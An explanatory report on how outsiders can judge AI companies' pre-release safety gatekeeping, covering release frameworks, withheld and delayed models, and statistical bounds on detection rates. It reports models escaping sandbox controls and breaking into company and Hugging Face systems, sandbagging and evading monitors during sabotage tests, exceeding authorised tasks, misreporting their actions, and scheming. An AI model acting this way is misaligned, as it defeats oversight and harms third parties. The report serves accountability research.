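# Judging AI Safety Gatekeeping from Records That Show Only Released Models

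## How AI models are cleared for release, and which decisions leave a record

Companies that build large AI models test them for danger before release. Testers look for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. They also check whether the model itself behaves badly, such as by deceiving its users. A company that finds a serious problem may fix the model, delay it, limit who can use it or drop it. Gatekeeping means using safety evaluation results to decide whether, when and in what form to release a model.

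Many large developers have promised in writing to halt a model's release or development under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve company policies. Nine include conditions for halting a release, eight include conditions for halting development, and only Cohere's includes neither.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether this gatekeeping works. A released model normally comes with a system card, the report in which its developer describes the evaluations and safeguards. Companies usually publish nothing about models they withhold or abandon. A company could therefore leave much the same public record whether its tests catch every dangerous model or none, since either way the public would see a series of released models, each with a card explaining why the company thought it safe enough. How much can an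 outsider learn about gatekeeping from such a record? If very little, what other evidence would help, and what would companies have to disclose before outsiders could measure how well their gatekeeping works?

### From training to release

OpenAI is a convenient example because it has published descriptions of each stage, though other companies' procedures differ in detail. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (staff use the model for real work) and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

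During research, the model trains and runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what it can reach. Some checks belong here, before there is anything to release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Before staff can use the model outside the sandbox, evaluators test its alignment, or whether it behaves as its developers intend, and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. One test replays old work sessions from Codex, the company's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to act. Staff then use the model while it has access to the internet and the company's Slack and source code, and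 their experience feeds into the release decision, 日本時事新聞 reports.

A version of the model becomes a candidate when the company seriously considers releasing it. The company compares the candidate's test results with thresholds it set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first classified a model as Critical in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced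 that Astra had met the threshold for cybersecurity.

A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, because it can respond by adding safeguards. Under rules of this kind, the company ordinarily responds to a bad result with a repair, meaning that it changes the candidate or its safeguards and then releases it. If repair is too slow or doesn't work, the company is left with a stop, which is a decision to withhold, delay or restrict the candidate because of an evaluation result. Judging gatekeeping only by counting withheld models therefore misses most of what such a framework is supposed to do.

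Outside organisations also test some candidates, usually late and briefly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often received the final checkpoint (a saved version of the model) shortly before release. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists access times disclosed by companies and testers. They range from three working days, for the UK's AI Security Institute on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to about four weeks, for METR on OpenAI's GPT-5. The list is a rough guide, because miclchen assembled it with an AI model and only spot-checked the entries, and because many companies disclose no duration. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The record of a released model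 can also be incomplete. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time.

The company decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the candidate's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk and recommends whether to release. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. When a model is approved, outsiders normally see a product launch with a system card, and learn only as much of the advisory group's reasoning as the card includes. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", but the promise doesn't cover candidates that are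 never released.

### Where a candidate can end up

A candidate can meet any of seven ends. The entries in the table describe the usual case, and companies sometimes volunteer more.

| End | Who knows of it | What the public normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchanged | Staff and any outside testers, then everyone | The model and its system card |
| Repair, then release | Staff, and outside testers if they saw the earlier version | The repaired model and its card, which may or may not mention the fault |
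| Delay | Staff, leadership, perhaps testers and business partners | Nothing, unless the company had given a date or a reporter finds out |
| Release to selected users only | Staff and the selected users | An announcement and perhaps a card, but few outsiders can check either against the model |
| Use only inside the company | Staff, perhaps assessors working on site | Nothing, or a mention in a research paper or incident report |
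| Abandonment | The teams involved and leadership | Nothing |
| Withdrawal after release | Everyone who used the model | The original card and the model's disappearance, with or without a reason |

These outcomes don't show why they happened. A company may delay a candidate because a test went badly or because it lacks the computers to serve it, and only the first kind of delay is a stop. A company could likewise restrict a model for safety or because it is expensive to run. OpenAI offers stronger cyber-defence and life-science capabilities to vetted experts through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company counts the vetting among its protections against attackers.

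More people now know about unreleased models, but the terms of their access limit what they can publish. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would have access to the company's internal systems: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access for six weeks to several models, including at least one that exists only inside the company. The complete findings go to the safety committee of OpenAI's board, but Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, so the public gets only the findings about released ones. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which are different, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because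 a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Government involvement has so far added little to the public record. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In December six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

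### Five meanings of "effective"

People who ask whether gatekeeping is effective may be asking any of five questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

The narrowest question is whether the test detects danger. A test can fail because it covers the wrong things. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A test can also fail because the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) calls this evaluation awareness and warns that a model capable of deception could appear benign in tests and act otherwise once in use. More testing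 of the same kind might not expose such a model.

Gatekeeping also requires that a detected risk change the release decision. At OpenAI, leadership may overrule the advisory group, so a model can be released unchanged despite a correct warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the same worry about outside assessors, whose work "may not amount to much" if companies give their findings little weight. To check whether warnings change decisions, an outsider would need both the recommendation and the outcome, which companies rarely publish together.

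Suppose a candidate model fails an alignment evaluation and is also slower and more expensive than a rival's product, and the company withholds it, citing safety. The test result may have been accurate, and the company may sincerely have acted on it, but if the company would have withheld the model anyway for commercial reasons, gatekeeping prevented nothing. Even a full list of withheld models wouldn't show whether the test made a difference unless it included the reasons for each decision and some grounds for believing them.

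Gatekeeping might also change how companies build models. Developers who know that a model must pass a test have a reason to train it differently from the start. If they succeed, the company will stop very few candidates, and its record will look like that of a company that never stops any. Developers may also learn to build models that pass the test without being any safer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes of roughly this kind. The company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and applies its main alignment methods at more stages. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. But it made these changes after a security incident and early signs of Astra's cyber abilities, so they are weak evidence that the prospect of a release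 test alone shapes training.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways a model can be dangerous before there is any release decision to make. Someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. METR still considers pre-deployment testing necessary, but a test just before public release does little about any of these risks. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a related criticism of outside evaluations, most of which have tested models through external interfaces although the risks depend on how developers use and govern the models internally.

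An incident in July 2026 showed that METR's argument applies in practice. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main actor was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, 日本時事新聞 reports. Even a perfect release process would not have prevented the harm, because this model was never going to go through one and the harm happened during a safety test. So withholding a model isn't automatically a success for safety, because some of the risk remains if the company keeps using it internally.

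### Terms for counting

The first two of these questions are the ones that numbers could answer most directly. Suppose a hypothetical company considers 20 candidate models in a year. Five are dangerous, meaning that releasing them unchanged would create more risk than the limit stated by the company or its regulator. The company withholds two of the five, repairs and releases one, and releases two unchanged. It also withholds three of the 15 acceptable candidates.

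- *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous candidates that gatekeeping stops or repairs. In the example it is three out of five, or 60%.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable candidates that gatekeeping stops: three out of 15, or 20%.
- The *denominator* is the full number of candidates, released or not, against which one can count stops. It is 20 here, although the public sees only 15 models. It also depends on a counting rule, since a company that treated every saved checkpoint as a candidate could report hundreds.
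- *Censoring* means that outsiders know a case exists but can't observe part of its outcome. The company announces, say, that it has shelved one of the five withheld models and doesn't disclose what the tests found.
- *Truncation* means that a case which fails some condition, here release, never enters the record. The company never mentions the other four withheld models, and nobody outside knows that there is anything to ask about.

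## The public record of AI models withheld, delayed or withdrawn

The public knows of only a few cases in which an AI company held back a model and cited safety as the reason. The first five rows of the table cover the main ones. The last three cover two training pauses and a withdrawal under US export controls, which are easy to mistake for such cases.

| Case | What happened | Stated reason | How the public learned | Later release |
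|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Release in stages, largest version last | Misuse, such as fake news | Company announcement | Full model after nine months |
| Claude Opus 4, early snapshot (Anthropic, 2025) | Outside tester advised against deployment; repair | Scheming and deception | System card of the repaired model | Repaired model, May 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Access for approved organisations only | Cyber capabilities | Company announcement | Safer version, June 2026 |
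| Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | Delay, repair, staged release | Possibly Critical cyber capabilities | Company announcement | 3 September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Withheld | Deception; exceeding authorised tasks | Newspaper report, then company confirmation | None, but GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| First training pause (OpenAI, summer 2026) | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on the newest models | Security and monitoring upgrades | Company announcement afterwards | Astra, in September |
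| Second training pause (OpenAI, September 2026) | Training and evaluation of the top models halted | A research model reached the internet | Press reports, then a company account | Training resumed 1 October |
| Fable and Mythos (Anthropic, 2026) | Withdrawal | US export controls | Public sources | Later versions of Fable |

### Models held back on safety grounds

GPT-2 was a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first, then larger ones, and held back the full model until November. It reported then that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, recalls GPT-2 as a model that OpenAI called too dangerous to release, but doesn't mention that the company released it nine months later. The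 case is a precedent for delaying a model over safety, but OpenAI had no written risk thresholds in 2019, so the case is poor evidence on whether test results decide releases.

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot, even internally. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had largely fixed the problem in later versions, and it released the model that May. Without that passage, outsiders would have seen an ordinary release. This is the only case in the table where the public can compare an outside tester's recommendation with the company's decision. It is also hard to count, because Anthropic may never have meant to release that snapshot. If every tested snapshot counts as a candidate for release, Anthropic withheld one and released another, but if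 the candidate is Claude Opus 4 as a whole, Anthropic repaired a model before releasing it.

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had approved, because it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for the general public. In June 2026 the company released a safer version, and one of its product heads, Dianne Penn, said it was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. The restriction counts as a stop under the definition used here, although the approved organisations had the model throughout.

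The delay of Astra is the most detailed case because OpenAI described it while it was happening. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and expanded testing of its safeguards. An official told Axios that OpenAI had also informed the White House of its plan to delay the release.

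In further tests, expert assessors had Astra attack a hardened web browser. The model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser. By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating and judged its new safeguards good enough for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also based a test on the Hugging Face incident. Models were given a very hard task and could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving it. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

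These figures compare Astra with an older model, not with Astra before the delay, so an outsider can't work out what the extra weeks changed. Some of the improvement came from much earlier in development, since OpenAI credits several long-running lines of alignment work, including changes to the first phase of training. The delay may have made the model much safer, or it may mainly have given the company time to add monitoring around a model that already behaved well.

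Outsiders also cannot tell how long the delay was. Twenty-seven days passed between the announcement and the release on 3 September, but OpenAI had never given a release date. The release came in stages, with a limited set of organisations getting the model first and paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened this to Anthropic's handling of Mythos. In the terms used here, Astra was a delay, a repair and a restriction within a single month, and a table that recorded only one outcome per model would omit most of that.

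Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI called this decline in monitorability serious but released the model, noting that the findings came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade its monitors.

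A few weeks later, worse results did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it kept to the tasks it had permission to do, and the other whether it told users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, adds that the model had used outside tools and services for things beyond its assignment without asking.

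OpenAI therefore released one model that had become harder to monitor and shelved another that had become less honest about its actions. The difference may be justified, because going beyond authorised tasks is a fault in ordinary use, while the monitoring failures appeared mostly when testers asked for them. But outsiders don't know which evaluations can block a release at OpenAI, or how bad a result has to be. Kobie reports that Jain described the decision to journalists as a matter of finding the right line between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult.

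GPT-6.1 Astra is still the clearest stop in the table. According to Gangwar, people expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so OpenAI is less likely to have dropped it for commercial reasons than if it had been a weak product. The company could hardly have dropped it unnoticed, because *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the earlier model, had already discussed 6.1 as a finished model. It is less clear whether OpenAI abandoned the model for good. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. If it made 6.2 by correcting 6.1, then 6.1 was repaired and released under a new name.

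All five cases come from two companies. The table alone can't show whether Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have stopped no models or have stopped some without disclosing it. It also leaves out faults that became known only after release, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

### Training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. The first pause began right after the Hugging Face incident in July, when OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then cleared the workloads one at a time. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused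 any of its AI development over safety.

The stated reason for the pause is hard to classify. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its infrastructure. Astra's early test results also contributed to the pause, so a researcher sorting pauses by whether a test result or an accident caused them would have to put this one in both groups.

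The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) adds that an agent in a training run got around the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents' unexpected activity on government websites. A coder would therefore have to choose between accounts of the trigger even for a pause that the company has confirmed.

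Neither pause counts as a stop here, because neither was a decision about releasing a particular candidate. The pauses may still have affected candidates. News that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra came in the middle of the second pause, when the company had halted the training and evaluation it would normally use to fix such a model. OpenAI gave the test results as its reason, and they may be the whole explanation, but the pause presumably made it harder to fix the model in time for October.

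Anthropic also had incidents in the same months but didn't pause. Its models gained unauthorised access to systems during testing after someone accidentally left them connected to the internet, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In August the company said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic's safeguards may have been better, or its standard for pausing may have been higher, but we can't tell which from the number of pauses at each company.

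OpenAI also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. This kind of slowdown can't be listed in a table of delays, because the company hasn't held back a particular model on a particular date. If safety work adds two weeks to every launch, gatekeeping could have a large effect while the number of known delays stays at zero.

### Delays with other causes

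The largest collection of delayed releases comes from GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its report *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

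Companies delayed or skipped the EU launch for 11% of 375 releases and the UK launch for 7%, a total of 68 cases. Those percentages come to about 41 and 26 releases, so the total apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or skipped in both places. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other factors, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The report's summary doesn't explain the other three.

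Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. Meta had the highest rates of delay, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. The most capable model of its day was delayed only once, when the Claude 3 Opus web app reached EU users 71 days later than users elsewhere, although European developers could build on the model from the start. Delays became rarer over time, perhaps because companies expanded their legal departments or regulators clarified the rules.

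The reasons companies give don't always match what researchers found. Euronews (2026) lists the EU's AI Act among the laws that companies most often cite for late launches, along with data protection rules and the Digital Markets Act. The GovAI researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, a contrast that Figueiredo (2026) put in the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The GovAI data can't rule out delays to later releases, because the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI had been in force for only ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable. Anyone coding safety stops from company statements should expect similar mismatches.

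Privacy law caused most of the delays on record, so the number of late launches is a poor measure of careful gatekeeping. The summary's breakdown lists no failed safety evaluations, though the "product readiness" group could include one.

But the dataset can't show that safety stops are rare either, because it was built from releases and compares Europe with the US. A company that found a model dangerous would normally hold it back everywhere. Astra was late in every market at once in August 2026, so this method would have recorded its delay as zero. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released anywhere, so it would have no row. The method suits a study of whether regulation keeps models out of Europe, but it misses the cases that matter most for judging gatekeeping.

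The same study mentions that US export controls, not a company evaluation, led Anthropic to pull both Fable, which had been widely available, and the trusted-access version of Mythos. The study suggests that US national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep frontier models out of Europe. An outsider who saw only that two powerful models had disappeared might well have recorded both as safety withdrawals. Fable later returned to the market in some form, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among current models in November.

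### Releases without the expected evaluations

In other cases, a company released a model even though its own rules or usual practice seemed to call for more testing first. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card that covered only the related GPT-5.4 Thinking. Two safety researchers complained that the company had released what was probably the world's best model for several risky kinds of work, including biological research, without any public safety evaluations. They had come across the gap while testing the earlier GPT-5.2, when they ran a biology benchmark on the Pro version by mistake, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed markedly higher scores. GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card of its own either.

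Commenters corrected the complaint, and the researchers accepted the corrections. OpenAI had handled its Pro models this way since at least o3-pro, when it said that the o3 card applied because both used the same underlying model. The Pro versions are probably the ordinary model with more computing power, which it uses to run several lines of reasoning and choose the best. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI explained that it had not repeated most evaluations for the Pro setting because the ordinary model's results were "strong proxies". It did repeat the biology tests, because the model was already close to the High threshold and extra computation could push it over.

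That exception is the strongest remaining argument for the complaint. OpenAI accepted that the Pro setting can matter when a model is near a threshold, but it published nothing that would let outsiders check whether GPT-5.4 Pro was near one. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, had asked only, in the case of o3-pro, that the company say so if it skips a full assessment because it expects similar results. Still, the two researchers thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, and they couldn't know what OpenAI had tested privately. The episode is good evidence of a gap in reporting, but much weaker evidence that a dangerous model was released.

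The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, has collected more serious cases. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes four, with the companies' replies.

The simplest case concerns xAI. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Outsiders therefore know the threshold, the score and the release decision. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model is, if anything, more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. The company may have made the model more honest, or it may have adjusted the model until it just passed.

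OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether that rating also required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI said that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it admits it has no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found no ambiguity in the text. No independent body could decide the question before the launch. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards may never come into force, because they depend on an ability the company can't measure well.

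Google's case depends on what counts as a new model. On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that further tests by Google had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible but unproven, and if Google did run the extra tests, it again failed at disclosure rather than testing.

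In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy, dropping its commitment to pause development when it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds. The company argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as a result. His remark bears on every case in this section because a strict rule may stop more models, or it may lead evaluators to report less danger, in which case the public sees a model that passed.

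Gallagher argues that companies consistently set aside safety commitments that conflict with shipping a model. Four cases chosen by a watchdog, the Midas Project, can't show how often this happens, and the group would not have heard about conflicts in which a company quietly held a model back. The cases do show that a company can get around a written threshold, even a numerical one, by how it interprets it, so a promise to stop is weak evidence that the company would.

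### What governments publish

A government that reviewed models before release could in principle keep a full list of candidate models, which outsiders don't have. None of the three governments with the most relevant programmes publishes such a list.

In August 2026, US officials briefed selected companies on the voluntary federal framework. Axios reports that it was still unclear how long a review would take and who would see the models, and that the framework didn't define which models were advanced or risky enough to need one. In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint test reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports described what the models could do but gave no verdict on whether to release them. Officials know of some stopped releases, since OpenAI told the White House about the Astra delay, but they haven't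 published a list.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its first public analysis of the results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, uses two years of testing to show how capabilities are changing. AISI can't block a release, so it has no refusals to publish. It could still report how often its findings led a company to delay or change a model, but the trends report doesn't include that number.

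China comes closest to a government gate. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching to the public. The agency publishes the name, company, region and date for each service that succeeds, and had listed 302 by the end of 2024. It doesn't list refused, withdrawn or pending applications, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate. Even a complete list would be an imperfect guide to dangerous models, because the assessment deals mainly with forbidden content and very little with weapons or hacking. It also covers services, several of which may run on the same model.

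## Why a list of released models cannot show how well gatekeeping works

Even if outsiders knew for certain which released models were dangerous, they couldn't tell how well a company's gatekeeping worked, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Different companies, same record

Let *p* be the share of candidates that are dangerous, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. To keep the arithmetic simple at first, assume that a company withholds every model it stops and never repairs one. Dangerous models that it misses and releases then make up *p*(1 − *s*) of all candidates, and acceptable models that it releases make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). The dangerous share among released models is

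$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

Company A considers 1,000 candidate models, far more than any real company would, so that chance hardly affects the results. A fifth of them are dangerous (*p* = 0.20). Its gatekeeping is good. It withholds 180 of the 200 dangerous models (*s* = 0.90) and only 40 of the 800 acceptable ones (*f* = 0.05). It releases 780 models, of which 20, or about 2.6%, are dangerous.

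Company B has no gatekeeping, but it builds safer models. It considers 780 candidates, 20 of them dangerous (*p* = 0.026), and releases them all. The public again sees 780 models, 20 of them dangerous.

Company C builds models as safe as B's but decides whether to release each one by tossing a coin. Of its 1,560 candidates, 40 are dangerous, and the coin toss withholds about half of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones. The public again sees about 780 models, about 20 of them dangerous. C's gatekeeping is worthless even though it withholds hundreds of models, because a dangerous model is as likely to be released as a safe one.

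Waiting for more releases wouldn't help, because after ten times as many, A and B would each have released 7,800 models, 200 of them dangerous. A trend wouldn't help either. If the share of released models that were dangerous fell from 5% to 2.6%, the company might have improved its tests or started building fewer dangerous models.

Econometricians call this an identification problem. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) contrasts it with statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. Manski credits the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed separating the two by assuming unlimited observations and asking what would still be unknown. Here, an outsider with unlimited observations would know that exactly 2.6% of released models are dangerous. That gives one equation with three unknowns, and for any sensitivity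 below 100%, some value of *p* satisfies it. Manski writes that more data can't solve such a problem, though better data may reduce it.

### What the number of candidates adds

The most obvious improvement to the data would be to include the total number of candidates considered. Suppose a company discloses that it considered 25 candidates, stopped five and released 20. Outsiders test the 20 and find one dangerous, but they know nothing about the other five except that they existed and were stopped.

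Charles Manski worked out in 1989 how much one can learn from data like these without assuming anything about the missing cases. His original example, which Molinari (2020) describes in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, was the chance that a homeless person has a home six months later, when researchers observe the outcome for only some people. The method starts by splitting the population into the part you can see and the part you can't. The dangerous share of all candidates is an average of the share among released models and the share among stopped ones, weighted by the size of each group. If *x* is the unknown dangerous share among the stopped models, then

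$$\text{dangerous share} = \frac{1}{20}\cdot\frac{20}{25} + x\cdot\frac{5}{25} = 0.04 + 0.20x$$

Nobody outside knows *x*, but it must be between 0 and 1, so the dangerous share of all candidates is between 4% and 24%. The data are consistent with any value in that range.

The same reasoning gives bounds on sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that the company caught. The dangerous models it caught make up 0.20*x* of all candidates, so sensitivity is 0.20*x* / (0.04 + 0.20*x*). This is 0 if none of the stopped models was dangerous and 5/6 if all of them were. Only five models were stopped, so the possible values can be listed.

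| Dangerous models among the five stopped | Dangerous share of all candidates | Share of dangerous models caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0 of 1 (0%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| 1 | 8% | 1 of 2 (50%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |
| 2 | 12% | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| 3 | 16% | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 21 (10%) |
| 4 | 20% | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 5 | 24% | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

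An outsider couldn't draw up this table without the denominator. The company might have stopped no models or 500, so the share caught could be anything from zero to nearly 100%.

The bounds on the dangerous share are 20 percentage points apart, which is also the share of candidates that the company stopped. In general, the gap between the bounds equals the share of the data that is missing. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an extreme example from American election polling. In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered a poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. If you assume nothing about the rest, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Similarly, the more candidates a company stops without explanation, the less outsiders can say about how dangerous its candidates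 were.

It would be a mistake to assume that the stopped models resemble the released ones, the way pollsters usually assume that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. If 5% of the stopped models were dangerous, just as 5% of the released ones were, then the company did no better than chance at choosing which models to stop. Anyone who made this assumption would therefore have decided in advance that the gatekeeping was useless. Taking the company's word that all five stopped models were dangerous is the opposite mistake, because it rules out false alarms in advance.

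An outsider could also make an intermediate assumption, such as that dangerous models are at least as common among the stopped candidates as among the released ones. At least one of the five must then have been dangerous, so the company caught at least half of the dangerous models. This assumption is plausible if the company stops models because of their test results, but it fails if the most dangerous models are also the best at passing tests. The stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

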